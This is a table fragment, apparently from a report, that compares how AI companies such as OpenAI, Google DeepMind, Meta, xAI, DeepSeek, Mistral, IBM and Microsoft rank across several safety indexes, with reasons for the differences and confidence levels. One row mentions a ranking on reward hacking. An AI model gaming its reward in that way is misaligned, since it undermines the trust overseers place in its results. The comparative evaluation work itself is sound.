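| OpenAI | Above Google DeepMind for FLI and SaferAI, below it for AI Lab Watch and the FMTI | Scope: how much research, planning and disclosure count beside written commitments | Medium |
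| Google DeepMind | Third for FLI, but third or last among the same companies for reward hacking | Measurement: which model represents the company | High |
| Meta | Just above Google DeepMind for SaferAI, well below it for FLI | Measurement: how strictly reviewers read the frameworks | Low |
| xAI | More open than Meta for AI Lab Watch, less open for the FMTI | Scope: information about risks or about the whole model | Medium |
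| DeepSeek | Fourth of eight shared companies in the FMTI, seventh for FLI | Scope: technical disclosure or safety procedures | Medium |
| Alibaba and Z.ai | C- for Current Harms, F for Risk Assessment | Missing evidence about their own tests | Low |
| Mistral | Last for FLI, whose index the company considers unsuitable | Missing evidence, more than any penalty for open weights | Medium |
| IBM | First in the FMTI, absent from the other three rankings | Scope: disclosure on any subject or management of severe risks | High |
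| Microsoft | Close to Google DeepMind for SaferAI, far behind it for AI Lab Watch | Scope: written commitments or evidence of safety work | Medium |
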